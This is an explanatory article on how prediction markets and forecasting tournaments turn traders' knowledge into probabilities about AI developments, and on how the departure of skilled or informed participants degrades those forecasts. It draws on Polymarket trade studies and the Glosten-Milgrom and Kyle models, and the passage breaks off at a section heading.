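# What happens to forecasts of AI developments when skilled and informed forecasters leave

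## How prediction markets and tournaments turn knowledge into a probability

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell contracts on whether an event will happen. A forecasting tournament asks participants for probabilities directly, scores them once the outcome is known and rewards the most accurate. Both produce a single number that outsiders can use without knowing who produced it. Both now regularly cover artificial intelligence. Polymarket, a large real-money exchange, has an AI category, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, lists AI among its main topics.

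The probability that a market or tournament produces can only reflect what its participants know, and some know far more than others. Gomez-Cram's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* describes a study of 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025. About 3% of the accounts made persistent profits, and those accounts did most of the price discovery, meaning that their trades moved prices towards the value that the available information supported. If so, losing a few skilled traders can hurt a forecast more than losing thousands of others. How much it hurts depends partly on how the platform calculates the probability.

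### Contracts and order books

The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who believes the event has a 70% chance expects each contract to pay 70 cents on average, and so expects to gain by buying at 60 cents or selling at 80. Such trades push the price towards the traders' estimates, which is why people read a price of 65 cents as a probability of about 65%. The price is only an approximate probability because trading costs money, contracts that take a long time to settle tie up cash, and some traders avoid risk.

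Contracts come in pairs, Yes and No, and each pair always pays exactly $1 in total. Polymarket opens a market by matching buyers whose offers add up to $1. If one person offers 60 cents for Yes and another offers 40 cents for No, the exchange takes their dollar and gives each of them the contract they bid on. It does not set the price itself. Unmatched orders stay in the order book, a public list of what buyers will pay and what sellers will accept. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, Polymarket displays the midpoint, 37%. If the spread exceeds 10 cents, it displays the price of the last trade instead, which may be old.

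A market's depth is how much money it takes to move the price by a given amount. Suppose sellers offer 100 Yes contracts at 68 cents, 200 at 70 cents and 1,000 at 75 cents. Buying the first 300 costs $208 and raises the lowest price on offer from 68 to 75 cents. A market with few traders and little depth is called thin.

Spread and depth determine how much knowledge reaches the price. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* points out that a small piece of information is less likely to be reflected in the price as trading costs rise. Someone who learns something worth one percentage point has no reason to trade on it if the spread costs three.

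A market on an obscure question may have no waiting orders. The operator can then supply an automatic market maker, a program that always quotes a price, raising the price of Yes after each purchase of Yes and lowering it after each sale. In a widely used design, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), a number called b sets how far each purchase moves the price and limits how much the operator can lose. That loss is a subsidy to people who correct the price.

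Platforms also differ in what participants stake. Polymarket's traders risk their own money, so a confident and wealthy trader can bet heavily. Manifold, a play-money exchange, gives each new user 1,000 units of its own currency, so anyone can join without risking savings. Some markets combine play money with cash prizes. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) studies one that gave each trader 1,000 points and paid about £70,000 in cash over a year and a half to those who increased their balance.

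A play-money market can take its price from a real-money market. Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, which had 104 traders, showed a value of $1,739 billion on 18 November 2026, but it took that figure from a futures contract that another venue sells for real money, so counting both as evidence would count the same traders twice.

### Reading a price: Anthropic's stock market value

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, made its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. On 4 November, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* split the possible values into seven ranges and added an eighth outcome, no IPO by the end of 2027. Four of the ranges looked like this:

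| Range | Price of Yes | Price of No | Implied bid for Yes | Spread | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 7.8¢ | 94.9¢ | 5.1¢ | 2.7¢ | 6.5% |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 68.3¢ | 37.3¢ | 62.7¢ | 5.6¢ | 65.5% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 21.0¢ | 85.0¢ | 15.0¢ | 6.0¢ | 18.0% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 11.1¢ | 96.8¢ | 3.2¢ | 7.9¢ | 7.2% |

In the leading range, anyone could buy Yes at 68.3 cents or No at 37.3 cents. Since a Yes and a No together are worth $1, an offer to sell No at 37.3 cents amounts to an offer to buy Yes at 62.7 cents. The spread is therefore 5.6 cents and the midpoint 65.5%. A trader who put the chance at 64% or 67% could not expect to profit from buying at either price, so the market's forecast is best given as a range, from about 63% to 68%.

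For this range, the same page showed a midpoint of 65.5%, a buying price of 68%, and a figure of 62.8% in a written summary. A newspaper could have quoted any of the three as "the odds".

The low-probability ranges are harder to interpret. For $2.00–2.25 trillion, the spread was wider than the midpoint, so the price was about as consistent with a 4% chance as with a 10% chance. Buying Yes on all eight outcomes would have cost $1.14 for a guaranteed payout of $1, while the eight midpoints added up to about 101%. Midpoints are therefore the better figures to quote, though the spread behind each one still matters.

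The amount traded does not measure depth either. Traders had exchanged $67,976 in the leading range since August, but that total does not show how many orders were waiting on 4 November or how many people had placed them.

A price also depends on how the contract defines the event. *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (Duprey, 2026) reports that on the morning of Anthropic's stock market debut, Polymarket traders gave a 28% chance that the company would close its first day worth more than $1.5 trillion, down from 90% a month earlier. Duprey attributes the drop to the share count. Polymarket multiplies the closing price by the shares outstanding, which made Anthropic worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. The fully diluted count, which includes shares the company may still have to issue, made it worth about $1.5 trillion.

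Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. A trader who had asked early which share count applied would have had valuable information without knowing anyone at the company.

### How a tournament combines forecasts

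Metaculus members forecast by setting a slider to a probability, without buying anything, and can change or withdraw their forecasts until the question closes. The platform combines these forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus hides this figure when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts do not anchor later ones. By default, the community prediction excludes bots, which are programs that forecast without a person deciding each time.

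In an example on the platform's help page, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is the median, 60%. If Bailey withdraws, the median of the remaining two forecasts is 50%, and the published probability drops ten percentage points although nothing has happened in the world. A member who stops paying attention without withdrawing has a slower effect, because the old forecast stays in the median and loses weight as others update.

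A median counts every forecaster equally, however confident they are. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who considers this a serious fault, because an expert who is sure the crowd is wrong cannot bet more and counts for as much as someone guessing. But a median also protects the forecast from absurd answers, since one extreme number barely shifts it. In a market, a person with an absurd estimate could move the price as far as their money allowed, until someone better informed traded against them. A tournament has no such correction, so it needs enough careful forecasters to outnumber the careless ones.

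### Accuracy and calibration

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast quality, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A tournament might ask forecasters whether a certain laboratory will release a new model in a given month, whether that model will reach first place on a public leaderboard that month, and whether it will pass a set score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, in the same month. One forecaster, who follows the laboratory closely, answers 80%, 10% and 10%. Another knows only that about a third of such events happen, and answers one third each time. The laboratory releases the model, but the other two events do not happen. The first forecaster's squared errors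 are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, an average of 0.02. The second's are 0.44, 0.11 and 0.11, an average of 0.22.

Calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Three questions are too few to check it, so imagine 300 similar questions, where the event happens in 100 of them. The second forecaster, who always answers one third, is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the first forecaster gives 80% on 100 questions, where 80 of the events happen, and 10% on the other 200, where 20 happen. The first forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.11 against 0.22. The second forecaster's answers match the overall rate but don't show which events are more likely than others.

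If the first forecaster quit and the second stayed, the published forecasts would remain perfectly calibrated while their Brier score doubled. A calibration chart alone would therefore not reveal that a platform's best-informed members had left, though good calibration is a merit, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* cites it as evidence of the platform's quality.

Metaculus scores members with a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability placed on the actual result. Under that rule, someone asked whether a fair die will land on six gets a higher score on average by answering 5% than by giving the true chance of 17%.

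### Whose departure matters

An informed participant is someone whose forecasts or trades carry information that the current forecast lacks. Bossaerts and colleagues note that this advantage can come from access to non-public information or from better analysis of public information. An insider, such as a laboratory employee who knows a release date, has confidential knowledge and may be decisive on a handful of questions but no better than others on the rest. Skilled analysts read the rules closely, know how often similar events have happened and update quickly, so their absence is likely to slightly reduce accuracy on many questions.

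Market makers, the people or programs that offer to buy and sell at posted prices, may have no opinion on the event. When they leave, the gap between buying and selling prices widens and less can be traded near those prices. Informed traders then have fewer insights worth trading on, so the market's forecast can get worse even before any expert leaves.

Noise traders trade for fun or out of loyalty and on average lose money to informed traders. In Gomez-Cram's account, the losses of the majority fund the informed minority. If noise traders leave, research becomes less profitable and the researchers may leave too. In tournaments, a sponsor pays the prizes, so nobody loses income when careless members leave. Their departure may also improve the forecast, because their numbers go straight into the median.

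### The kinds of question about AI

Many AI questions ask when a laboratory will release a model or announce some corporate step. The price depends on the deadline as well as the event. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) reported that on Kalshi, another real-money exchange, a contract on an IPO announcement by the end of the year stood at 75% on 19 October 2026, while for much of October the contract with a 1 November deadline implied almost no chance. The laboratory's staff, and partners with early access, have the clearest advantage on such questions. Outsiders can only study past release patterns and watch for leaks.

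Leaderboard questions are about which company's model will hold first place on a given day. Staff know what their company is about to submit, and the leaderboard's operators may see results early, but a patient outsider can learn a lot from the size of the current lead and the margin of error in the ratings. For benchmark questions, the people who wrote or maintain the test know things like how many answers in its key are wrong, and therefore how high any model can score.

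Nobody already knows when a long-range AI milestone will be reached. Metaculus counts its question on when artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will arrive among its most cited. Laboratory staff may learn the latest research results sooner than others, but a forecast years ahead also depends on judgements about money, regulation and what will count as artificial general intelligence. Forecasts on such a question may not be scored for many years, and until then a platform has little direct evidence of which forecasters' departure would most reduce its accuracy.

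## Identifying whose participation makes a market forecast accurate

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so anyone can follow an account from its first trade to its last. Several groups of researchers have used these records to look for the accounts that move prices towards the truth. Ranking accounts by profit is a poor way to find them, because an account can also earn a lot through luck or by charging other people for quick trades.

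### Testing for skill by redrawing an account's bets

*Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, an April 2026 working paper by Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, attributes most price discovery to 3% of accounts. It uses every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025, across 210,322 markets. The Jerusalem Post puts the number of separate events at 98,906. One event can have several markets, as Anthropic's valuation did.

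The difficulty is telling skill from luck. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, sets out how the test does this for each account:

1. Calculate the account's real profit or loss.
2. Keep the event, market, size, price and time of every trade, and redraw only its direction, buy or sell, at random. Trades on the same event change together, because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" is really one bet.
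3. Calculate the profit that the redrawn trades would have made, and repeat 10,000 times.
4. Find the share of redraws that did at least as well as the real account. If it is below 5%, the account counts as a skilled winner.

Reversing a trade turns its gain into an equal loss, so the test amounts to tossing a coin for the sign of each event's result. Suppose an account traded on ten events, winning $100 on nine and losing $100 on the other, for a profit of $800. Ten coin tosses produce nine or more heads about 1% of the time, so this account passes. Another account lost $100 on each of nine events and won $10,000 on the tenth, for a profit of $9,100. Half of all possible sets of tosses would give at least that much, because only the direction of the large bet matters, so the test treats this account as lucky.

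| Class | What puts an account there | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Fewer than 5% of redraws did as well | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | A profit that chance could explain | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | A loss that chance could explain | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | More than 95% of redraws did as well or better | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Behaviour typical of supplying liquidity | 0.1% |

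The researchers then split the events at random, classified accounts on one part and tested them again on the other. Of the accounts rated skilled on the first part, 44% were rated skilled again on the second. In published studies of mutual fund managers, only about 10% keep a skilled rating.

The 44% repeat pass rate is stronger evidence of skill than the 3.14% overall pass rate, because if the first passes had been pure luck, no more than about 5% of those accounts would have passed again. An account trading at random has up to a 5% chance of passing, so a 3.14% pass rate would be unremarkable if every account had traded often. But many accounts have traded on too few events to pass. Even if an account won on all four of its events, one random redraw in 16, or 6.25%, would do as well, which is above the 5% threshold. Nechepurenko describes the main classification as restricted to accounts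 with at least ten events, but the 54,477 skilled accounts are 3.14% of about 1.73 million, which is roughly everyone on the platform. The share among regular traders must therefore be higher than 3%.

### What the test can mistake for skill, and what it misses

The design can make unskilled accounts look skilled when they bet on heavy favourites. An account might buy Yes at 95 cents on ten unrelated events, each of which really has a 95% chance. Its owner knows nothing that the price doesn't already reflect, yet the account has a 60% chance of winning all ten bets. If it does, only one redraw in 1,024 will match it, so it will look highly skilled. It would often pass on a second set of events too. Trades at such extreme prices are common, with Polymarket users placing 63% of their trades below 10 cents or above 90 (Edelstein 2026, *Study*).

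An auditor can avoid this problem by randomly redrawing the outcomes instead of the trade directions, giving each 95-cent contract a 95% chance of winning. The auditor can then check whether the account did better than the prices it paid would predict.

Other results from Gomez-Cram and his co-authors do not depend on how the test handles favourites. Skilled accounts' orders predict both the next price change and the final outcome, whereas orders from someone buying favourites at fair prices would not predict the next price change. According to the abstract of Jensen's IAQF seminar, *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), the skilled minority reacts to public news when it arrives, trades against the crowd's mistakes and removes inconsistencies between prices for the same thing.

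The test misses most insiders. Someone who opens an account, makes one well-informed bet and leaves has too short a record, so the test classifies that person as a lucky winner. The researchers therefore added a rule that flags an account as a possible insider if it opened within seven days before an event, traded only on that event, stopped once it settled, and had at least $1,000 in trades and $1,000 in profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, whose median profit was about $2,758. Their net buying strongly predicted final outcomes, but Nechepurenko points out that curious newcomers, single-purpose bots and people who open a new account for privacy can all fit the description. Nobody has checked the flagged accounts against a list of known insiders.

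The sample is also a limited guide to AI forecasts, because sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of its volume, and technology shared the rest with culture, economics and finance. A skilled account might belong to someone who reads basketball injury reports quickly, which doesn't help predict a model release. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) points out that studies of Polymarket traders have not separated knowing whether an event will happen from knowing when, a distinction that matters because many AI questions are mostly about the date.

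As of May 2026, Nechepurenko knew of no public release of the account labels or the code, so an operator who wants a list of the skilled accounts has to run the test again.

### Who makes the money

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) examined profits on Polymarket using 588 million trades, worth $67 billion, made between November 2022 and March 2026. It found that the top 1% of profitable users, somewhere between 7,000 and 10,000 accounts, took 76.5% of all profits. Successful traders mostly post limit orders, which wait in the order book at a chosen price, while unsuccessful ones mostly accept the prices already on offer.

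This concentration is weak evidence of superior information. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes such concentration as a general property of betting markets and of derivatives markets open to the public, noting that about 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits in 2015. Posting limit orders is not a reliable sign of skill either. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), which shares three authors with the paper, explains that the biggest losers also supply liquidity.

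Akey and colleagues are also more doubtful about persistence. They find that monthly results persist modestly and suggest that this may reflect sample selection instead of skill. Accounts that do badly tend to stop trading, so those still trading in a later month are not a representative sample of those that started.

Their result is compatible with the 44% because the two teams measured different things. The random split mixed early and late events, so an account whose method worked throughout 2024 and failed in 2025 could look skilled in both parts. Comparing one month with the next shows whether success continues. Judging whether a forecast will suffer when a trader leaves next month requires this month-to-month evidence, which is weaker.

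The studies also suggest that many of the largest winners would fail the skill test. In the 2023–2025 data, skilled winners and market makers together took a little over 30% of gains, and lucky winners took the rest. If that split held in the larger sample, where the top 1% of winners took 76.5% of gains, then at least 45% of all gains went to top-1% accounts that the test could not distinguish from lucky ones. Some of these accounts may belong to insiders or to skilled traders with short records. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading is unlikely to explain their results.

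### Profit, skill and price discovery

An account's profit is what it earned, and its skill is its ability to consistently do better than the prices it pays imply. An account can be profitable or skilled without contributing much to price discovery.

Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes a paper by Joshua Della Vedova that separates picking the right side from getting a good price. Across 222 million trades, casual users picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Automated traders entered markets more than eight days before settlement on average. Casual users entered about three days before, often after the price had moved. Someone who buys at 85 cents needs to be right 85% of the time to break even. Della Vedova found that no type of trader beat the accuracy that prices implied,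 although an average over a whole type could hide a small group that did.

When traders copy others, profit becomes a worse measure of who brings information to a market. In markets on major military events, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that one class of wallet, which it calls Orcas, consistently bet first, and larger traders and bots followed. The Orcas earned the highest returns on their bets, but the followers took most of the total profit. If a follower left, another could copy the same signal, but the followers would have nothing to copy if the Orcas left.

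Price discovery can be measured with the Brier score. For each trade, take the squared error of the price before it and subtract the squared error after it:

credit = (outcome − price before)² − (outcome − price after)²

The credits add up to the total improvement between the opening and closing prices. Suppose a market opens at 40 cents, closes at 90 and settles Yes after four trades:

| Trader | Price before | Price after | Error before | Error after | Credit |
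|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40¢ | 50¢ | 0.36 | 0.25 | +0.11 |
| Ben | 50¢ | 30¢ | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.24 |
| Chloe | 30¢ | 50¢ | 0.49 | 0.25 | +0.24 |
| Dev | 50¢ | 90¢ | 0.25 | 0.01 | +0.24 |

Chloe and Dev get the same credit, but Chloe only undid Ben's mistake. If Ben and Chloe had both stayed away, the price would still have closed at 90 cents. Dev's credit would also be misleading if Dev was just the first to react to a public announcement that hundreds of others saw a minute later.

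Ranking traders by profit gives yet another order. In a thin market, as many AI markets are, Ana might have moved the price by buying 100 contracts at an average of 45 cents, for a profit of $55. Someone like her would not stand out in a ranking by profit across the whole platform.

The method also misattributes price changes that happen without a trade. A market maker can respond to news by cancelling an order at 50 cents and posting a new one at 60, which moves the price before anyone trades. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) points out that Polymarket's public record contains only completed trades. The method therefore credits the change to whoever trades next. The most successful accounts rely heavily on limit orders, so the method probably understates their contribution.

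### Whether the other 97% matter

Some evidence supports the idea that a platform could lose the other 97% of its accounts without harm. According to Gomez-Cram, the majority generates most of the volume without making prices more accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) adds evidence from anonymized trades in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Among people with few trades, where they lived was associated with which side they took. There was no such association among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for most of the volume and had the most influence on prices.

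Still, the 97% includes people whose knowledge the test cannot detect. Accounts with fewer than five events can't pass it, which rules out an insider who makes one trade. Some of the accounts classed as lucky winners are surely informed. We also can't learn much about a particular market from an average over the whole platform. A question about a benchmark might attract 40 traders, and the one who has found errors in the benchmark's answer key may never have used Polymarket before. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* notes that a small market without noise traders may do better, but that useful information may also be spread across so many people that only a large crowd can bring it together.

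The skilled minority can correct the crowd only if it can bet enough. On PredictIt, a US political market that limited each trader to $850 per contract in 2016, traders' positions matched their registered party more closely than on Kalshi. Under such a cap, the forecast's accuracy depends much more on who makes up the crowd.

The 97% also pay for much of the accuracy through their losses. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading* reports that 69% of accounts in Akey and colleagues' sample lost money, even though a contract priced at 35 cents paid out about 35% of the time. Three of those researchers later estimated that about 40% of users were in profit, which is inconsistent with 69% losing, so the exact proportion is uncertain. A Bloomberg analysis, described in Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis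 Shows*, found that more than 100,000 wallets had lost at least $1,000, nearly twice as many as had gained that much. Apart from a small group of top winners, users lost a net $131 million.

Bartlett and O'Hara used 41.6 million Kalshi trades to study how such losses support a market. They compared contracts about one company or person with contracts about broad measures such as stock indices. Trades moved prices more in the single-name contracts, and the moves lasted, which suggests that informed people were trading. Market makers in those contracts won 63.4% of the time, earning 16.34 cents per contract when they won and losing 23.13 cents when they lost. Their net profit was 1.91 cents per contract, more than double their profit on the broad contracts. People who paid too much for Yes supplied this profit and covered the market makers' losses to informed traders, so the market makers stayed.

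Losing a random few thousand of the 97% would therefore probably do little harm to a large market's forecast. If most of them left, the market would lose money that keeps market makers and researchers trading. In a small market, losing just 40 people could ruin the forecast if they were the ones keeping it accurate.

### Auditing one market

Someone who relies on a particular Polymarket forecast can audit it after it settles:

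1. Download every trade, with its time, price, size and accounts. Include related markets, such as the same model release with a different deadline, because an informed trader may have used those instead.
2. Group accounts that seem to belong to one person, for example because they received money from the same source. Edelstein reports that sophisticated users probably operate several wallets.
3. Calculate each group's credit from the change in squared error. Then repeat the calculation using the price an hour after each trade. Credit that disappears came from temporary moves.
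4. Mark the time of each relevant public announcement. Separate the traders who moved the price before it from those who reacted afterwards, and check whether any of the early ones were copying an earlier trader.
5. For each group with a large credit, look up its other trades on similar topics. If it has traded on at least ten such events, redraw the outcomes using the prices as probabilities and see how often chance does as well.
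6. List new accounts with only one event separately. Their skill can't be judged, and a one-time insider may not return for the next question.
7. Repeat the audit on other markets of the same kind. A trader who earns a large credit in several of them is someone whose departure the operator should worry about.

LeCompte's *Whale Wisdom* describes a quicker check that Wan Chu Cheong and Ane Tamayo applied to 435 Polymarket markets on company earnings. They ranked each market's traders by the value of their net positions and compared the accuracy of the largest traders with that of the rest. The check is good enough for a first look, but it favours wealthy traders over knowledgeable ones and would miss Ana.

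Kalshi's public data support only part of the audit because they include each trade's price, its size and which side accepted the waiting offer, but not who traded. An outsider can still test whether trades as a whole carried information by measuring how far prices move after purchases and whether the moves last. Bartlett and O'Hara measure these moves in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a move from 90% to 95% reflects much more new information than one from 50% to 55%. They also found that the direction of very one-sided trading in single-name contracts priced between 30 and 70 cents helped predict the outcome.

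Nechepurenko's information leakage score uses only prices. It measures the share of a market's total price move, from opening to outcome, that happened before the news became public. If a market on a model release opened at 40 cents, stood at 70 a minute before the announcement and settled Yes at 100, the score is 30/60, or 50%. The score depends heavily on which moment is treated as the time the news became public. Nechepurenko scored one market on US forces entering Iran at 0.11 using the event time from news reports, and at −0.33 using an hour before settlement instead.

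None of these methods can show whether one person or 50 moved a Kalshi price, whether the same people traded in other markets, or whether any of them has since left. Only the exchange can answer those questions, so anyone who depends on its forecasts would need the exchange to run the audit or to share trades with a consistent anonymous code for each trader. Even where accounts are public, a wallet address does not reveal its owner's name or employer, and the owner of a wallet that stops trading may have quit or opened another one.

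## Calculating what a departure should do to a price

An audit can show whose trades improved a price. Estimating how much worse the price would be without those people requires a model of trading, and the usual starting points are two models published in 1985. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom's model gives the number of orders it takes for a price to get close to the truth. Albert Kyle's gives the error that remains with a given number of informed traders. In both, market makers trade with informed traders and noise traders and cannot tell them apart.

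### How many orders a price needs

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models a market maker who posts a bid and an ask for a single unit. Traders arrive one at a time, and each accepts one of the two prices or leaves. The market maker can change both prices after every trade. In the simplest version, informed traders know the outcome, noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell, and competition reduces the market maker's expected profit on each trade to zero.

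Take a contract with a 50% chance at the start, and let m be the share of orders that come from informed traders. If the event is going to happen, every informed trader buys and so do half of the noise traders, so buy orders make up m + (1 − m)/2 = (1 + m)/2 of all orders. If it isn't going to happen, only noise traders buy, and buy orders make up (1 − m)/2. Because both outcomes were equally likely, a buy order raises the probability of the event to (1 + m)/2, and the market maker has to charge that much to break even. By the same reasoning the bid is (1 − m)/2, so the spread is m. If informed traders place 20% of the orders, the market maker buys at 40 cents and sells at 60.

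After each trade the market maker repeats the calculation from the new probability. This is easiest in odds, where 50% is 1 to 1 and 95% is 19 to 1. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and each sale divides them by the same number. With m at 20% the multiplier is 1.5, and it takes about 7.3 more purchases than sales to reach 19. If the event is going to happen, 60% of orders are purchases and 40% are sales, so purchases gain a lead of one for every five orders. The price therefore needs about 36 orders to reach 95%. For any m, the average number is

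orders = ln 19 ÷ [m × ln((1 + m)/(1 − m))]

| Informed share of orders | First bid and ask | Spread | Average orders to reach 95% | Typical price after 36 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40¢ and 60¢ | 20¢ | 36 | 95% |
| 10% | 45¢ and 55¢ | 10¢ | 147 | 67% |
| 5% | 47.5¢ and 52.5¢ | 5¢ | 588 | 54% |

The formula is approximate because the lead of purchases over sales has to be a whole number. Rounding the lead up gives 40, 150 and 600 orders.

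Halving the informed share halves the spread and quadruples the number of orders needed for the price to approach the right answer. Because trading becomes cheaper, someone who judged the market by its spread would wrongly think it had improved. In a market with 20 orders a day, the three rows correspond to about two days, one week and one month. The price of a contract on whether a laboratory will release a model within two weeks would usually approach the right answer in time at an informed share of 10%, but not at 5%.

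The narrow spread also lasts longer. Once a market maker has learned the outcome, informed traders pose little risk, so the spread shrinks towards zero. Glosten and Milgrom point out that if trading goes on long enough for the price to reflect the outcome in both cases, the average spread over the whole period is about twice as wide with 10% informed orders as with 20%. To see the effect of a departure on spreads, an operator should therefore compare two markets at similar stages, such as their first days.

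In a real market, the total number of orders also falls when informed traders leave. Suppose a market receives 200 orders a week, 40 of them informed, and half of the informed orders disappear. The informed share falls from 20% to 11% (20 of 180 orders), and the price needs about 119 orders instead of 36. At the lower order rate, this takes 4.6 days, up from 1.3 before the departure. The 3% of Polymarket accounts that researchers rate as skilled cannot be used as the value of m, because m is a share of orders and skilled accounts may place far more than 3% of them.

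The model also assumes that market makers know m. If they still assume 20% after the share has dropped to 10%, they move the price too far after each order, so it reaches extremes quickly but is often wrong. When the price first goes above 96% or below 4%, it is on the wrong side about 4% of the time if the true share is 20%, but about 17% of the time if the share has dropped to 10% and market makers haven't noticed. An unnoticed departure can therefore make a forecast overconfident as well as slow.

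The departure of informed traders sometimes helps a market. The noise traders above accept any price, but Glosten and Milgrom also worked through a version in which noise traders value the contract differently and stop buying when it costs too much. If too many arrivals are informed, no ask price lets the market maker break even, and sales stop until the insiders leave or their information comes out another way. If this version is applied to a $1 contract with a 10% chance of paying, no ask price works once informed traders make up about 13% of arrivals. At a 50% chance, the limit is half of arrivals. A few insiders can therefore stop trading most easily in long shots. Barring a laboratory's employees might revive trading in an unlikely outcome at their own company, but the market would lose what they know.

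### How much error remains when informed traders leave

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market in which informed traders choose how much to trade. All traders submit their orders at the same time. Market makers see only the total and set the price equal to the contract's expected value given that total.

An informed trader who knows that a contract is underpriced by d buys too few contracts to correct the price fully, because a larger order raises the price of every contract in it. If each contract bought raises the price by λ, an order of x contracts earns x(d − λx) on average. This profit is greatest at x = d/(2λ), which moves the price halfway to the true value. With two equally informed traders, each allows for the other's order and buys d/(3λ), so together they move the price two-thirds of the way. Kyle's paper solves the case of one trader, and the same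 steps show that N traders move the price N/(N + 1) of the way on average, leaving 1/(N + 1) of the initial variance.

Variance here is the expected squared gap between the price and the contract's final value. For a yes/no contract, that is the expected Brier score. A contract that starts at 50% has a variance of 0.25.

Each of N informed traders earns σvσu/((N + 1)√N) on average. Here σv is the standard deviation of the contract's value, which is $0.50 for a $1 contract with a 50% chance of paying out, and σu is the standard deviation of the noise traders' combined order. The table uses a σu of 1,000 contracts, which means noise traders' net purchases or sales are usually below about 1,000, and then a σu of 500.

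| Informed traders | Variance remaining | Expected squared error | Price move per 1,000 contracts (σu = 1,000) | Profit each (σu = 1,000) | Profit each (σu = 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.250 | 0¢ | – | – |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 | 25¢ | $250 | $125 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.083 | 24¢ | $118 | $59 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.063 | 22¢ | $72 | $36 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.050 | 20¢ | $50 | $25 |

The expected squared error rises most when the last informed traders leave. Going from four informed traders to three adds about 0.013, while going from one to none adds 0.125, about ten times as much.

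The profit columns show how many informed traders the market can support. If the research needed to learn the outcome costs $60, three traders enter, because a fourth would earn only $50. If noise trading halves, only one enters, because a second would earn only $59. The remaining variance then rises from a quarter to a half, even though nobody has shut out or discouraged informed traders. If the research cost $58, two traders would stay and a third of the variance would remain. If σu fell below 240 contracts, even a lone trader could not recover the $60.

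The same figures can be used to work out whether a market can replace someone who leaves. Suppose one of the three traders takes a job that forbids betting. The remaining two now earn $118 each, and a newcomer would earn $72. If the newcomer can do the research for $60, someone has a reason to step in and the price regains its accuracy. If a substitute would have to spend $80 because the person who left had unusual access or experience, nobody steps in and the remaining variance rises from a quarter to a third. An operator can therefore judge how much a departure matters by estimating what it would cost someone else to find out the same things.

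These results describe a single round of trading. Kyle also solved the case in which one insider trades continuously until the outcome becomes public. The insider's information enters the price at a constant rate until none is left. On a 30-day contract, half the variance would remain after 15 days and a tenth after 27. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) shows that when several traders are equally informed, competition forces most of their information into the price very quickly. So if a departure leaves only one informed trader, the closing price may be as accurate as before, but the price halfway through may be a much worse forecast.

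Kyle's model assumes that the contract's value follows a normal distribution, which allows any value, but a yes/no contract can only end at $0 or $1. A normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 50 cents puts about 32% of its probability below zero or above a dollar, so the dollar figures in the table are rough. The pattern of large effects from the last departures is more trustworthy than the exact fractions. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* notes that Back and Baruch (2004), in *Information in Securities Markets*, reworked Kyle's model for an asset that can take only set values and a market that ends at a random time. That version better fits a contract on a product launch with no fixed date.

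### Why some error always remains

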